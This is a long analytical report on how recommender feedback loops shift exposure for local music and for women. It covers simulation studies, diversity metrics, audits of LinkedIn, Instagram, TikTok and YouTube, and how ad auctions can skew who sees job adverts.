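Local music made up 18% of users' listening but about 11% of the recommendations they received from NeuMF. The local share of Polish users' records fell by 47% under NeuMF but rose by 29% under ItemKNN. Both runs used the same starting data and the same rule for accepting songs, so the algorithm determined whether the share of Polish music fell or rose.

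ItemKNN's average stayed steady even though individual users' records changed greatly. If one person's local listening rises from 10% to 30% and another's falls from 30% to 10%, the average stays at 20% but neither record matches the person's original taste. The researchers measured such changes with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average and here ranges from 0 to 1. Of the five personalised algorithms, ItemKNN changed individual records most, with a score of 0.12, and LightGCN changed them least, with 0.08. ItemKNN also best preserved users' taste for popular or obscure music, so a check on popularity bias alone would have missed these changes.

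A minority taste can shrink without any single majority taste replacing it. American music gained significantly in fewer combinations of country and algorithm than the number in which local music lost ground. Lesota and colleagues infer that songs from many countries gradually replaced local ones, mainly because local music had a small share to begin with.

A small amount of data did not always lead to large changes. Users in Finland, Poland, Russia, Japan and Italy generally saw the largest shifts between local, American and other music. Canada, Australia, Norway and the Netherlands also had relatively few users, but their shifts were smaller, perhaps because people there already played less domestic music. The country labels refer to the place most closely associated with each artist, so the results show little about the language or culture of the songs.

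### Why diversity can rise and fall at once

In 2018 Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt published *How algorithmic confounding in recommendation systems increases homogeneity and decreases utility*, an early simulation of homogenisation using synthetic data. Mansoury and colleagues report that it measured how many items each user shared with her most similar neighbour. In the simulation, the feedback loop made users more alike, which made the recommendations less useful to them.

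Homogenisation is only one of several changes that people call a loss of diversity. In an invented example, Ana plays only song A, Ben only song B and Chloe only song C, twice each. Each then follows a recommendation to replace one play with a different song, so Ana now plays A and B, Ben plays B and A, and Chloe plays C and A.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Songs per listener | 1 | 2 |
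| Individual Gini coefficient | 0 | 0 |
| Collective Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.22 |
| Average Jaccard index | 0 | 0.56 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here x is the number of plays a song gets, n is the number of songs and x̄ is the average number of plays per song. A value of 0 means every song gets the same number of plays, and a value near 1 means one song gets almost all of them. The Jaccard index is the number of songs two users have both played divided by the number that at least one of them has played. It equals 1 minus the Jaccard distance used in the study of TikTok comments.

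Each listener hears more songs than before, yet total listening is more concentrated and the listeners have more in common. The individual Gini coefficient doesn't reflect the increase in songs per listener because it measures only how evenly people divide their plays among the songs they have heard. Someone who plays two songs ten times each scores 0, while someone who plays one song 11 times and nine others once each scores 0.45, despite hearing five times as many songs.

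Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found a similar pattern in a simulation based on the purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers. They varied the adoption rate, the share of purchases that customers choose from the recommendations. Simulated customers chose their other purchases from a list of generally popular items (40%), their own past favourites (40%) and unfamiliar items (20%).

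After two simulated years, individual Gini coefficients were 11% to 35% lower with full adoption than with none, depending on the algorithm, which means customers spread their own purchases more evenly. Under most algorithms, however, purchases across all customers were more concentrated, with a collective Gini coefficient up to 28% higher. The average overlap between customers was 110% higher under LightGCN but 33% lower under NeuMF, so recommendations did not always make people more alike. Individual diversity barely changed for the least active tenth of customers.

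When individual diversity rises but collective diversity falls, researchers call it the diversity paradox. Barlacchi and colleagues note that Lee and Hosanagar had already found it in a field experiment with collaborative filtering at an online shop, so it also occurs outside simulations.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited*, by many of the same researchers, argues that the gain in individual diversity is an illusion. It repeats the simulation with data from Amazon and Last.fm and follows each run month by month. The steady fall in individual diversity mentioned earlier occurred at every adoption rate.

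This argument seems to go too far. In one run the adoption rate was zero, meaning nobody followed a recommendation, so the fall in that run must come from the rule for people's own choices. That rule gives popular items and past favourites most of the places on the list. To isolate the recommender's effect, a researcher has to compare different adoption rates at the same date. In that comparison, people who followed recommendations usually still had more evenly spread consumption at the end. Their consumption narrowed over time, but it started out more diverse.

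The monthly results show that measuring only at the end of a run can hide a decline. The results also depend heavily on the data. Overlap between users rose markedly over time in the Amazon simulation but fell slightly in the Last.fm simulation, where people chose from many more items.

Individual diversity can rise even as a minority user's original tastes are being lost. Someone who played only folk music and now plays half folk and half chart hits has a more diverse listening history, but folk's share has halved. An assessor should therefore compare what each group consumes with what the same group consumed at the start, as the studies of film genres and local music did, and measure diversity separately.

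### What simulated users leave out

Most of these simulated users cannot search for items the system doesn't recommend, so the simulations may overstate how quickly a minority taste disappears from the log. These users also cannot leave the system, so the simulations do not measure any loss caused by a sampling loop.

How simulated users choose from a list may matter less. In *It's Not You, It's Me*, Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024) compared four rules for doing so over five rounds of music recommendation. Some users listened to all ten recommended artists, some to a random half, and some were likely to stop before the end of the list. A fourth group behaved like the third but was also 10% more likely to listen to male artists. Which rule users followed had little effect on the gender balance of the recommendations, while changing the ranking had a much larger effect. However, none of the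 rules let users look beyond the list.

*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) used an even simpler rule, in which users chose one of 30 recommended items at random. Some algorithms still became less diverse and more biased towards popular items over time. This kind of loop can therefore arise even when users don't prefer items at the top of the list.

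None of these simulations adds new films, songs or users, as a real service would. In the one by Mansoury and colleagues, nobody can rate a film twice, so a keen romance fan may eventually run out of well-known romances. Her rating history would then move towards other genres even if the algorithm predicted her tastes perfectly. Lesota and colleagues had each simulated user accept only one song per round to reduce this problem.

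The data also poorly represent a modern feed. MovieLens 1M users joined in 2000, long before film streaming became common, and rated each film once. A video app records repeated viewing and may retrain every night. The Last.fm and Amazon data are closer to such a feed, but *The Diversity Paradox revisited* had only 366 Last.fm users after filtering.

The gender comparisons divide people into men and women, so they don't show how non-binary users fare. Ferraro and colleagues included non-binary artists in their data, but only 950 of the 436,789 artists were non-binary, too few to analyse. A group average can also hide the people most at risk. A woman who loves action films may get excellent recommendations while a man who loves romance gets poor ones, and comparing women with men would not reveal either case. Grouping users by their initial tastes would test more directly whether unusual tastes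 survive.

A simulation also treats the starting log as a record of what people like, even if earlier recommendations have already distorted it. On the imaginary video service, the log already understated folk fans' interest in folk music, so a simulation that started from it would show no loss if folk's share stayed the same. The company could avoid this mistake by surveying a sample of users about what they want to watch, using their answers as the starting point, and repeating the survey after several retrainings.

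## Measuring how much exposure women's work and profiles receive

A music service can work well for its female listeners and still bring female musicians few listeners. A musician's exposure depends on how often the service recommends her and how high it places her. Suppose two lists of ten songs each include three by women and, as in the earlier example, a listener's attention to the song in place k is proportional to 1/k.

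| Places of the women's songs | Women's share of the list | Women's share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, 5th and 8th | 30% | 28% |
| 8th, 9th and 10th | 30% | 11% |

An assessor who only counts songs would rate the two lists as equally fair.

### Share and position in music recommendations

Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *Break the Loop*, measured both women's share of recommendations and their position in the ranking. They trained a form of matrix factorisation on the listening histories of 112,291 Last.fm users, covering 33,325 solo artists. Women made up 25.4% of the recommended artists and 25.3% of users' previous listening, so by share alone the model added almost no bias. However, the first woman appeared on average at position 6.8 and the first man at 0.6, counting from zero.

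The first woman would tend to appear later than the first man even in a random order, because there are fewer women artists. When Ferraro and colleagues recommended artists at random, the first woman appeared at position 3.3 on average and the first man at 0.3, counting from zero. The trained model placed the first woman twice as far down the list as the random order did.

That does not prove that the model ranked women lower in each list, because the first man also appeared later than in the random lists. If the model had only moved women down, the first man would have appeared earlier. Differences between listeners probably explain part of the result. Suppose one listener's recommendations are 45% women and another's are 5%, both in random order. Women's average share is 25%, but the first woman appears on average at position 1.2 for one listener and 19 for the other, so the average across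 both is about 10. The average for the first man is 0.4. Both averages are later than they would be if each list were 25% women.

To separate the two explanations, an assessor could calculate women's share of attention in each listener's list and compare it with their share when the same list is shuffled. If women get less attention than in the shuffled lists, the ranking places them low. If they don't, their average position reflects how unevenly the service distributes women among listeners. That could still be a problem, because many listeners would rarely hear a woman.

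Women's share of recommendations can rise while they still appear lower in the list than men. When Ferraro and colleagues recommended individual songs, women's share rose to 29.0%, above their 25.3% share of listening, but the first woman appeared at position 24.9 on average and the first man at 4.7.

### Moving men down the list for 20 rounds

Before designing a remedy, Ferraro and colleagues interviewed nine musicians, seven of them men. All nine supported promoting women's music but generally opposed steering listeners towards particular genres. One wanted the change to be gradual so that users wouldn't leave, while another wanted an equal split enforced.

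The researchers then tested a simple re-ranking that moves every man down by a fixed number of places. With a shift of 7, a man at position 3 drops to 10, so a woman at position 9 overtakes him. They ran it for 20 rounds of retraining, in which simulated users listened to all ten recommended artists.

A shift of 7 places raised women's share of recommendations almost 2 percentage points above their original share of listening, and reduced ranking quality by an average of 4.9%. Ranking quality is measured by nDCG, which gives more credit for relevant artists near the top. A shift of 20 places raised women's share by more than 6 points and reduced ranking quality by 15.0%. Both shifts lowered ranking quality by roughly 2.5% per percentage point gained.

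The re-ranking had to move fewer artists as the rounds went on, because the retrained model began to recommend more women by itself. The feedback loop, which can entrench a gender gap, helped to narrow it here. Ferraro and colleagues favour a shift of 7 because it eventually brought the first woman and the first man to similar positions. Women's share was still only about 27%, short of the equal split that some of the musicians wanted.

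Real listeners would skip some of these artists, which would weaken the effect. The loss of quality is also uncertain, because the researchers calculated it from artists whom users had already played. Recommending a woman whom a listener had never heard of but would enjoy therefore does not raise the score.

### Books, bands and listeners who prefer women

Whether a model adds bias against women depends on the algorithm and the data. *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (Shakespeare, Porcaro and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2018 study by Ekstrand and colleagues of book recommendations. In that study, algorithms based on similar users or items roughly reproduced the gender balance of the authors in each reader's history, while matrix factorisation favoured male authors.

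Shakespeare and colleagues tested music recommenders with a measure called bias disparity:

bias disparity = (share of recommendations − share of history) / share of history

If women make up 20% of the artists a group has played and 15% of those it is recommended, the disparity is −25%. In two Last.fm datasets, all four algorithms tested had a negative disparity for women and a positive one for men. A list of the most popular artists was the most biased. Matrix factorisation and an algorithm based on similar users were the least biased, so the result for books did not hold for music.

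The researchers then selected listeners for whom women made up more than 60% of the artists played. Recommendations for this group exaggerated the preference for women instead. The algorithms seemed to amplify whichever preference was in the majority, rather than favour men. This second test is weaker evidence because only about 100 listeners in one dataset and 400 in the other qualified. For most listeners, women made up less than a fifth of the artists played, so amplifying existing preferences would usually reduce women's exposure.

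Leaving out bands may have reversed one of these results. In the study by Ferraro and colleagues, which included only solo artists, a list of the most popular artists gave women 32% of recommendations, more than their share of listening. Shakespeare and colleagues also included bands, which they classified by the gender of most members. The most-played male acts were often bands, such as Radiohead and the Beatles, so leaving out bands removes many of the men at the top. An assessor should therefore report results with and without bands.

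### How recommending friends of friends can lower women's visibility

Exposure on a social network also depends on whom the service suggests following. Many networks suggest friends of friends, meaning people followed by those a user already follows. Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) prove in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* that, in a network with randomly arranged links, such a system recommends people roughly in proportion to their number of followers, because someone with ten times as many followers can be reached through ten times as many people.

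Su and colleagues also studied Twitter's launch of these suggestions in 2010. Over the following weeks, accounts with at least 100,000 followers gained new followers about 50% faster than before, while those with fewer than 10,000 gained them about 15% faster. They did not look at gender, but if more of the most popular accounts belong to men, the same process would favour men.

In 2018 Ana-Andreea Stoica and colleagues examined whether this could happen on Instagram, where most users were women. *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women* (Martineau, 2018) describes their data as likes and comments among 550,000 users, 54% of them women, from before the app made it easy to connect with friends of friends. Men were 1.2 times as likely to react to a man's photo as to a woman's, while women were 1.1 times as likely to react to a woman's photo as to a man's.

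This small difference is enough to leave women with less than half of all reactions, despite their majority. If everyone reacts equally often and in these proportions, 45.5% of men's reactions and 52.4% of women's go to women. Women therefore receive 0.46 × 45.5% + 0.54 × 52.4% = 49.2% of all reactions. Following a second link in the same way, as a friend-of-friend system does, lowers their share to 48.9%.

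The second step changes the average very little, so the larger gap must come from the most popular accounts. The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* explains that the number of people with at least x recommendations fell at different rates for women and men as x increased. Suppose equal numbers of women and men have at least one recommendation, but the number of women falls in proportion to x^(−1.2) and the number of men in proportion to x^(−1). Women then make up 39% of people with at least 10 recommendations, 28% of those with at least 100 and 20% of those with at least 1,000.

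Stoica and colleagues applied two common friend-of-friend algorithms to the Instagram data. NYU Journalism's *How algorithms pick winners and losers* reports that women were 52% of the top 0.1% of users by engagement but received 26% of the recommendations within that group. Martineau gives similar figures of 26% and 28% for the two algorithms but defines the percentages differently, so it is unclear exactly what they measure.

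These are predictions of what the algorithms would have recommended. The researchers did not observe Instagram's own suggestions or how users responded to them. They accounted for how much people posted, but differences in the photos might still explain some of the gap. A later analysis of Instagram, *A Unified Seeding Framework* (2020), found that women made up about 54% of those giving likes and 59% of those receiving them, so women can do well on average even if few reach the very top.

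Stoica and colleagues also proved that, in a simpler network model with a minority group, the minority's share of links settles below its share of members, and friend-of-friend suggestions reduce its share of links further. In this model, newcomers link to existing members, sometimes by copying someone else's link, and accept members of the other group less readily than their own. The proof does not directly cover women on Instagram, who were a majority. The gap there depended on men preferring their own gender more strongly than women did.

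In *Link recommendations*, Ferrara, Espin-Noboa and colleagues (2022) repeatedly applied five algorithms to artificial networks. Four of the algorithms favoured people who already had many incoming links. The algorithms were especially likely to make minorities less visible when the minority and majority each preferred to link to the other group, so a preference for one's own group is not the only possible cause of reduced visibility.

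### Science videos on YouTube and TikTok

Women's exposure can vary greatly between platforms. *The Gender Gap in Science Communication on TikTok and YouTube* (Eizmendi-Iraola, Peña-Fernández and Morales-i-Gras, 2025) compared five leading men and five leading women on each platform. The women received 3.1% of the group's views on YouTube and 56.6% on TikTok.

On YouTube, the men had 17 times as many subscribers and 31 times as many views, so the difference in subscribers explains much of the gap in views but perhaps not all of it. Appeal to viewers, as measured by likes, does not explain the gap, because the women received one like for every 21 views and the men one for every 47. On TikTok, the men received more likes per view but had fewer views.

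With ten accounts per platform, one person can change the conclusion. The most-viewed woman on TikTok received 396 million of the women's 885 million views, and without her, women's share of views falls from 56.6% to 41.9%. The study also has no baseline that separates the effect of recommendations from differences in subject, language or channel age, so it shows that these women had very unequal exposure on the two platforms, but not that YouTube's algorithm caused it.

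### Who appears first in LinkedIn's candidate search

Recruiters use LinkedIn Talent Search to find job candidates, so someone ranked low can miss out on an interview. In 2019, LinkedIn described a remedy for unequal positions. If women make up a share p of the candidates the search retrieves, the number of women in the first k places should be p × k, rounded up or down. For example, if 40% of the retrieved candidates are women, the first 25 should include exactly ten women.

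In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2026) tested the system in 2025 using rankings of about 26,000 candidates. They inferred gender mainly from first names, and these inferences matched their manual labels 95% of the time. In nearly all searches based on real job adverts, women were under-represented in the first 25 places. The gap was close to zero after about 75 places.

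Part of this improvement is automatic. The target is women's share of the whole list, so the gap must reach zero by the end of the list, and some lists had fewer than 200 candidates. The top of the list matters most, because recruiters may never reach the fourth page.

Behzad and colleagues also used LinkedIn's own measure, called skew:

skew = ln(share of the first k places / target share)

If women's target is 40% but they fill five of the first 25 places, their skew is ln(0.20/0.40) = −0.69. Men's skew is ln(0.80/0.60) = +0.29, although both figures reflect the same five-place shortfall for women. Skew therefore exaggerates differences for the smaller group. LinkedIn had reported that its remedy raised the average skew of the worst-off group in the first 100 places from −0.259 to −0.011. In the 12 searches with the most complete data, the auditors found significantly lower values at 25,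 50, 75 and 100 places. Rounding did not explain the gap at the very top.

The audit can't show what went wrong. LinkedIn may have changed its method since 2019, or its records of gender may differ from the auditors' guesses. The auditors used a cheaper version of the product that hides candidates too distant from the account holder, although they concentrated on searches with few hidden profiles. They also used the retrieved candidates as their baseline, so the test would not detect if the first stage of the search left out qualified women.

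Exposure may also be unequal over a week even if the ranking is fair on the first day. When Behzad and colleagues repeated searches on five consecutive days, women dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 about 7 percentage points more often than men. The auditors could not tell whether candidates had found jobs or the system had reordered the list. A recruiter who returns later is less likely to notice someone who disappeared after a day, so assessors should measure how long candidates stay visible as well as where they rank.

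### The LinkedIn profile experiments

In late 2025, many women on LinkedIn changed their profiles to appear male and reported much greater reach for their posts. The table draws on Hinchliffe's *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (2025), Women's Agenda's *Women on LinkedIn see engagement spike after switching profiles to 'male'*, and an AFP report published by Mathrubhumi.

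| Person | What she changed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Lucy Ferguson | Name, for 24 hours | Impressions rose 818% compared with the previous seven days |
| Megan Cornish | Gender setting, and the wording of her posts and descriptions | Views rose 400% |
| Jo Dalton | Pronouns | Reach rose 244% |
| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting only | People reached rose 220% |
| Cass Cooper | Profile, which then presented her as a Black man | Visibility fell |

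LinkedIn denied that gender was the cause. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, its head of responsible AI, Sakshi Jain, said the feed's systems do not use age, race or gender to determine visibility. She added that the company had tested some of these posts and found that gender and pronouns did not affect their distribution. The quoted statement contains no figures that an outsider could check.

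The women's results are weak evidence because other factors could explain them. Cornish rewrote her posts in a style that research associates with men, so the new wording may have attracted more readers. Others used male names or photographs with a stick-on moustache, and colleagues may have stopped to look because the change was funny or unusual. Posts about the experiment were also part of a popular argument, which may have drawn more attention to them.

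Reach varies greatly from week to week. Suppose 500 women change their gender setting, the change has no effect, and each has a 5% chance that her reach will at least triple for other reasons. About 25 will see an increase of 200% or more. If those 25 announce their results and most of the others say nothing, the change will appear to have a huge effect. People are also more likely to try such a change after a bad week, when their reach would probably have recovered anyway.

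The experiments also tested different things. Changing only the gender setting, as Taylor did, can show whether the ranking uses that setting. Changing a name or photo also changes what readers see. If readers react more often to men, a ranking that learns from reactions could give men more exposure without using gender. LinkedIn's denial would then be true, but the feed would still disadvantage women.

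### Bias through proxies

A proxy is a signal that carries information about something the model does not use directly. Jain listed position, industry, network and activity among the signals the feed uses, all of which can differ between women and men. Hinchliffe argues that if men have an advantage in business, such signals will give them one on LinkedIn too.

Suppose a network has 1,000 members in finance, 300 of them women, and 1,000 in education, 700 of them women. The feed gives each finance post 200 views and each education post 100 views.

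| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Average views in finance | 200 | 200 |
| Average views in education | 100 | 100 |
| Average views overall | 130 | 170 |

Women get 24% fewer views than men, even though the feed doesn't use gender and treats women and men in the same industry identically. An experiment that changes the gender setting on a profile would not detect this gap, because the change would have no effect.

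Whether this gap is unfair depends on the baseline. The feed may reflect demand if readers value finance posts twice as much, but if those posts get more views only because the feed has promoted them for years, comparing people within the same industry hides the effect of the loop. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Wu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that some definitions of fairness are incompatible and that the right one depends on the product. An assessor should report the gap both within and across industries.

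Proxies are hard to remove because many are also useful. A recruiter needs to know a candidate's occupation, for example. Leaving out gender can also prevent a company from correcting a gap. The remedy LinkedIn described for Talent Search requires knowing which candidates are women. For the feed, TechCrunch's *OK, what’s going on with LinkedIn’s algo?* reports that LinkedIn said it uses demographic data only for testing, including tests of whether different creators' posts compete on equal terms. LinkedIn may therefore have the data to measure bias through proxies even if its ranking never uses that data.

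### A test that could settle the question

The dispute combines three questions, and each needs its own experiment.

| Question | What to vary at random | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Does the ranking use the gender setting? | The setting alone | Impressions per post |
| Do readers react differently to women? | The name and photo on the same post, shown in the same position | Reactions per impression |
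| Do proxies reduce women's exposure? | Whether the ranking can use a signal such as industry | The gap in impressions between women and men |

Outside researchers could answer the first question with volunteers. They would record each woman's normal reach for several weeks, then randomly assign half the women to change the setting. Participants would keep their names, photos and writing styles unchanged, and nobody would mention the experiment online. The researchers would choose the test's length and outcome measure in advance and publish everyone's results. Participants shouldn't switch the setting back and forth, because followers gained in one week could raise their reach in the next.

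The number of volunteers needed depends on how much reach varies. A few viral posts could dominate an average, so the researchers should compare the logarithms of impressions. Suppose these have a standard deviation of 1, so reach commonly differs by a factor of almost three. The researchers would then need about 470 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 1,730 in each group. If changing the setting really multiplied everyone's reach by nine, fewer than ten women in each group would probably be enough.

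The second experiment needs LinkedIn's cooperation and authors who agree to appear under another name. It would hold each post's position fixed, so the ranking could not cause a difference in reactions. LinkedIn could then check whether its ranking turns a small difference in reactions into a much larger difference in exposure.

Only LinkedIn can run the third experiment, and it already has some of the tools. *Responsible Design through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, 2020) describes how the company uses the Atkinson index to measure the effect of product changes on inequality. In one common version, the index is 1 minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the ordinary mean. If a woman gets 100 views and a man gets 400, the geometric mean is 200 and the ordinary mean is 250, so the index is 0.2. It would still be 0.2 if the woman got 400 views and the man got 100, so LinkedIn would also need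 to compare women with men directly.

Such an experiment should follow new members for several months, because they have no history from the old ranking. A small early difference in reach could affect how many followers they gain, and therefore how many people see their later posts. LinkedIn would also have to repeat the tests after major changes to the feed. PPC Land (2026) reports that LinkedIn described a rebuilt system based on large language models in March 2026, so even a perfect test from late 2025 might not apply to the current feed.

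## Testing whether feeds, adverts and search results spread gender stereotypes

A network that gives women's posts a fair share of exposure can still fill its users' feeds with videos telling women to stay at home. These videos harm women through how they are portrayed, but they create a feedback loop only if seeing stereotypes makes people believe them more, the belief changes what people do, and the system learns from their behaviour. Researchers have often tested what feeds, job adverts and image searches show, but much less often whether these effects follow.

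### An Instagram account that liked sexist videos

*Suggerito per te* (2026), by the Italian branch of the charity ActionAid, reports that misogynistic content can reach people who have never looked for it. De Juliis describes the experiment behind this claim in *A un ragazzo bastano 9 minuti per trovare il primo video sessista* (2026). The researchers created four Instagram profiles and used two of them only to scroll. On the other two, one male and one female, they searched for a topic, watched the first three results in full, liked them and went back to Instagram's suggestions. Whenever a sexist video appeared on these two profiles, they watched it to the end and liked it too.

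The active male profile started by searching for football. After 85 seconds, 15 videos and five likes, it received its first video about "alpha males". The first openly misogynistic video came after 9 minutes 45 seconds, by which time the profile had also searched for video games and finance. By the seventh session, 47 of 50 suggested videos presented rigid gender roles or discriminatory messages.

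The time of 9 minutes 45 seconds depends largely on how fast the researchers scrolled. The misogynistic video was the 122nd, so they spent an average of less than five seconds on each one. Someone who watched each video for 20 seconds would have taken about 41 minutes to reach it. Counting videos avoids this problem, but the count still has to be compared with a baseline. If 1% of the videos Instagram shows to everyone were misogynistic, an account would have a 71% chance of seeing at least one among its first 122, even without personalisation.

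Chance cannot explain 47 out of 50, but the account had been liking sexist videos for several sessions. The result is good evidence that Instagram responded strongly to those likes. We can infer little from it about what a boy who skips such videos would see.

AgoraVox Italia's *Le piattaforme social e l’odio contro le donne* gives more figures from the experiment, which covered 1,400 videos. The female profiles received 97 videos about cleaning and the home, and the male profiles received two. However, the researchers chose search topics that people associate with men or with women, so the searches may have caused much of this difference. After a search for dating, 82% of the male profile's videos were "toxic", a label that covers rigid gender roles as well as hostility, and 30% were misogynistic. The female profile mostly received videos about domestic subordination and beauty care. To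 isolate the effect of gender, the researchers would have to run the same searches on male and female profiles from the beginning.

Three days after the last search, with no further interactions, the share of misogynistic videos in the male profile's feed had risen from 46% to 57%. This suggests that the feed does not quickly return to neutral. But if each percentage comes from about 50 videos, the 11-point increase has a standard error of about 10 points, so it could be noise.

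### Accounts that avoided sexist videos

A test by the girls' charity Plan International UK comes closer to showing what the feed recommends unprompted. Its researchers set up six TikTok accounts for fictional 13- to 16-year-olds with interests such as football, gaming, dance and music. According to the charity's *Tackling online harm*, the researchers scrolled for up to 20 minutes a day over five days and engaged only with videos that matched each character's interests. They never searched for or interacted with harmful content.

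Plan International UK's *TikTok's drip-feed of misogyny forces boys and girls into separate online worlds* (2026) reports that the girls' accounts received videos promoting unrealistic beauty standards and luxury. The boys' accounts received misogynistic videos and videos glorifying wealth, physical strength and emotional isolation. Hits Radio's *Online feeds telling young people ‘how they should look and behave’* reports that the charity considered the feeds "clearly gendered" within 20 minutes. One account, for a 13-year-old girl interested in music, dance and drama, later received videos about sadness and then about suicide and self-harm.

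This design removes the likes that complicate the Instagram result, but it doesn't isolate gender. If a girl's account follows dance and a boy's follows football, their feeds will differ even if TikTok ignores gender. "Clearly gendered" is also a judgement, and it covers content as different as an expensive skincare routine and a video mocking feminism. An assessor should report these separately, because a feed could contain a lot of skincare routines and almost no videos mocking feminism.

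For *We unleashed Facebook and Instagram's algorithms on blank accounts* (2024), Guardian journalists in Melbourne created profiles for a generic 24-year-old man on a blank phone and opted out of advert tracking. After three months without any input, the feeds were full of sexist and misogynistic content. The journalists tested only one fictional man in one city, with no matching woman for comparison.

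### Earlier audits of the manosphere

Several older audits looked for videos from the manosphere, a loose network of anti-feminist and male-supremacist communities and influencers. In *Recommending Toxicity*, Baker, Ging and Andreasen (2024) used ten phones, five for TikTok and five for YouTube Shorts. On each platform, two accounts searched for manosphere topics, two searched for topics such as football and gaming, and one was a control that engaged with nothing in particular. The four active accounts on each platform went through eight rounds of 50 videos, with a search between rounds. The researchers watched and liked the top five results of each search, and any toxic video that appeared in the feed.

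The table shows the share of toxic videos for the accounts with general interests. "Toxic" here includes manosphere, reactionary right-wing and conspiracy content.

| Account | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, aged 16 | 0% | 12% | 38% | 56% | 88% |
| TikTok, aged 18 | 0% | 2% | 16% | 46% | 64% |
| YouTube Shorts, aged 16 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 76% | 60% |
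| YouTube Shorts, aged 18 | 6% | 70% | 56% | 98% | 72% |

For three of these four accounts, the largest increase came between rounds 4 and 5, just after the researchers had searched for "hot girls". Because that search wasn't neutral and the accounts had also been liking toxic videos, the increase doesn't show what an interest in football alone would lead to.

In the last round, right-wing and conspiracy videos made up slightly more than half of the toxic content across the four active TikTok accounts. The younger TikTok account's videos were 78% reactionary right-wing content and only 6% misogynistic or anti-feminist content. On YouTube Shorts, by contrast, most of the toxic content came from the manosphere.

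Two YouTube accounts also received manosphere videos before their first search. Both belonged to fictional 18-year-old men who had not yet shown different interests. In the first 50 videos, one account received ten toxic videos and the other received three. This shows that such content can appear without a search, but also that the amount can differ considerably between very similar accounts.

Baker and colleagues describe other audits with similar results. In 2022, the charity Reset Australia ran ten fictional male accounts on YouTube, and all ten received videos hostile to women or feminism. In 2024, Regehr and colleagues found that the level of misogynistic content on TikTok's main feed rose fourfold over five days. According to the Irish Examiner's *Social media algorithms ‘amplifying misogynistic content’*, TikTok replied that the method did not reflect how real people experience the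 app. The company added that it proactively detects 93% of the content it removes for breaking its rules on hate, a figure that leaves out any hateful videos it never removes.

### How far to trust a handful of accounts

TikTok's feed changes so much that even a careful audit can go out of date. In early 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to repeat two earlier studies of what personalises the feed (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). The earlier studies did not measure misogyny, but they used the same kind of test account as audits that do. The replication took about nine person-months, partly because one team's code was incomplete and the other's was no longer available.

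Mosnar and colleagues ran pairs of accounts, usually through four sessions of 250 videos, and compared the videos' hashtags. Two accounts that behaved identically had an average similarity of only 10%. Across all control accounts with the same set-up, similarity ranged from 2% to 28%. A difference between one boy's feed and one girl's feed may therefore be no larger than the difference between two identical boys' feeds.

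Some of the original findings no longer held. The earlier studies found that following a creator affected the feed most, while the new one found that watching a video did. The result also depended on the measure. In three of four comparisons, the popularity of the recommended videos showed no more personalisation than in the control accounts, although hashtags revealed changes. TikTok's own records lacked most of the likes and follows the accounts had made through its website but included actions in the mobile app as normal, which is a reason to run such tests on phones.

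The researchers also repeated some scenarios within a short time and found no significant differences. The results of such a test can therefore be reliable for a few weeks but wrong a few years later, after the algorithm, content or app has changed.

Their result on watching matters for any test in which researchers claim not to have interacted with harmful videos. A researcher who lingers on a sexist video to classify it may cause TikTok to show more like it. However, watching only part of a video had little effect in this study, while watching it four times had a strong effect. Auditors should record how many seconds they spent on each video, and classify the videos later from a screen recording.

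Small tests are better at showing that something can happen than at showing how often it does. If a test has only one active male account and it receives misogynistic videos, the share of identical accounts that would receive them could still be as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. If six out of six accounts receive them, the share is probably at least 61%. Both figures apply only to accounts that follow the test's script, and real boys behave differently.

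Comparing male and female accounts takes many accounts of each, because even identical accounts are shown different videos. Suppose the share of stereotyped videos varies between identical accounts with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Researchers would need about 35 male and 35 female accounts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. They could also ask teenagers to donate their viewing histories, which are more realistic but don't let researchers vary one thing at a time.

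### How an auction can skew a job advert

Adverts allow a cleaner test, because a researcher can buy one and see who receives it. *Algorithmic Bias?*, a 2019 paper by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, reports a field test of an advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They ran it on Facebook in 191 countries and targeted both women and men. Over 20% more men than women saw it, although women who saw it were more likely than men to click. Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that other advertisers, especially retailers, pay more to reach young women, and so outbid the careers advert.

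Platforms sell each view in an auction. If we ignore adjustments for an advert's quality, the platform ranks an advert by what it expects to earn from showing it:

value of a view = bid per click × predicted chance of a click

Suppose an employer bids $1 per click and the model predicts that 2% of people will click, so each view is worth 2 cents. If the highest rival offer for a man's view is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 4 cents, the job advert wins half the auctions for men. If the range for women is 0 to 5 cents, it wins only 40% of theirs.

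| Situation | Auctions won for women | Auctions won for men | Women's share of the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prices and same predicted clicks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Higher rival offers for women | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| Predicted click rate of 1% for women | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| Both | 20% | 50% | 29% |

The employer makes the same bid for everyone in all four rows. In the second row, the model has no gender bias either, and the gap comes entirely from what other companies pay. In the third row, the gap comes from the model's click prediction. If women do click half as often, the prediction is accurate on average, but a woman who would have clicked is still less likely to see the advert.

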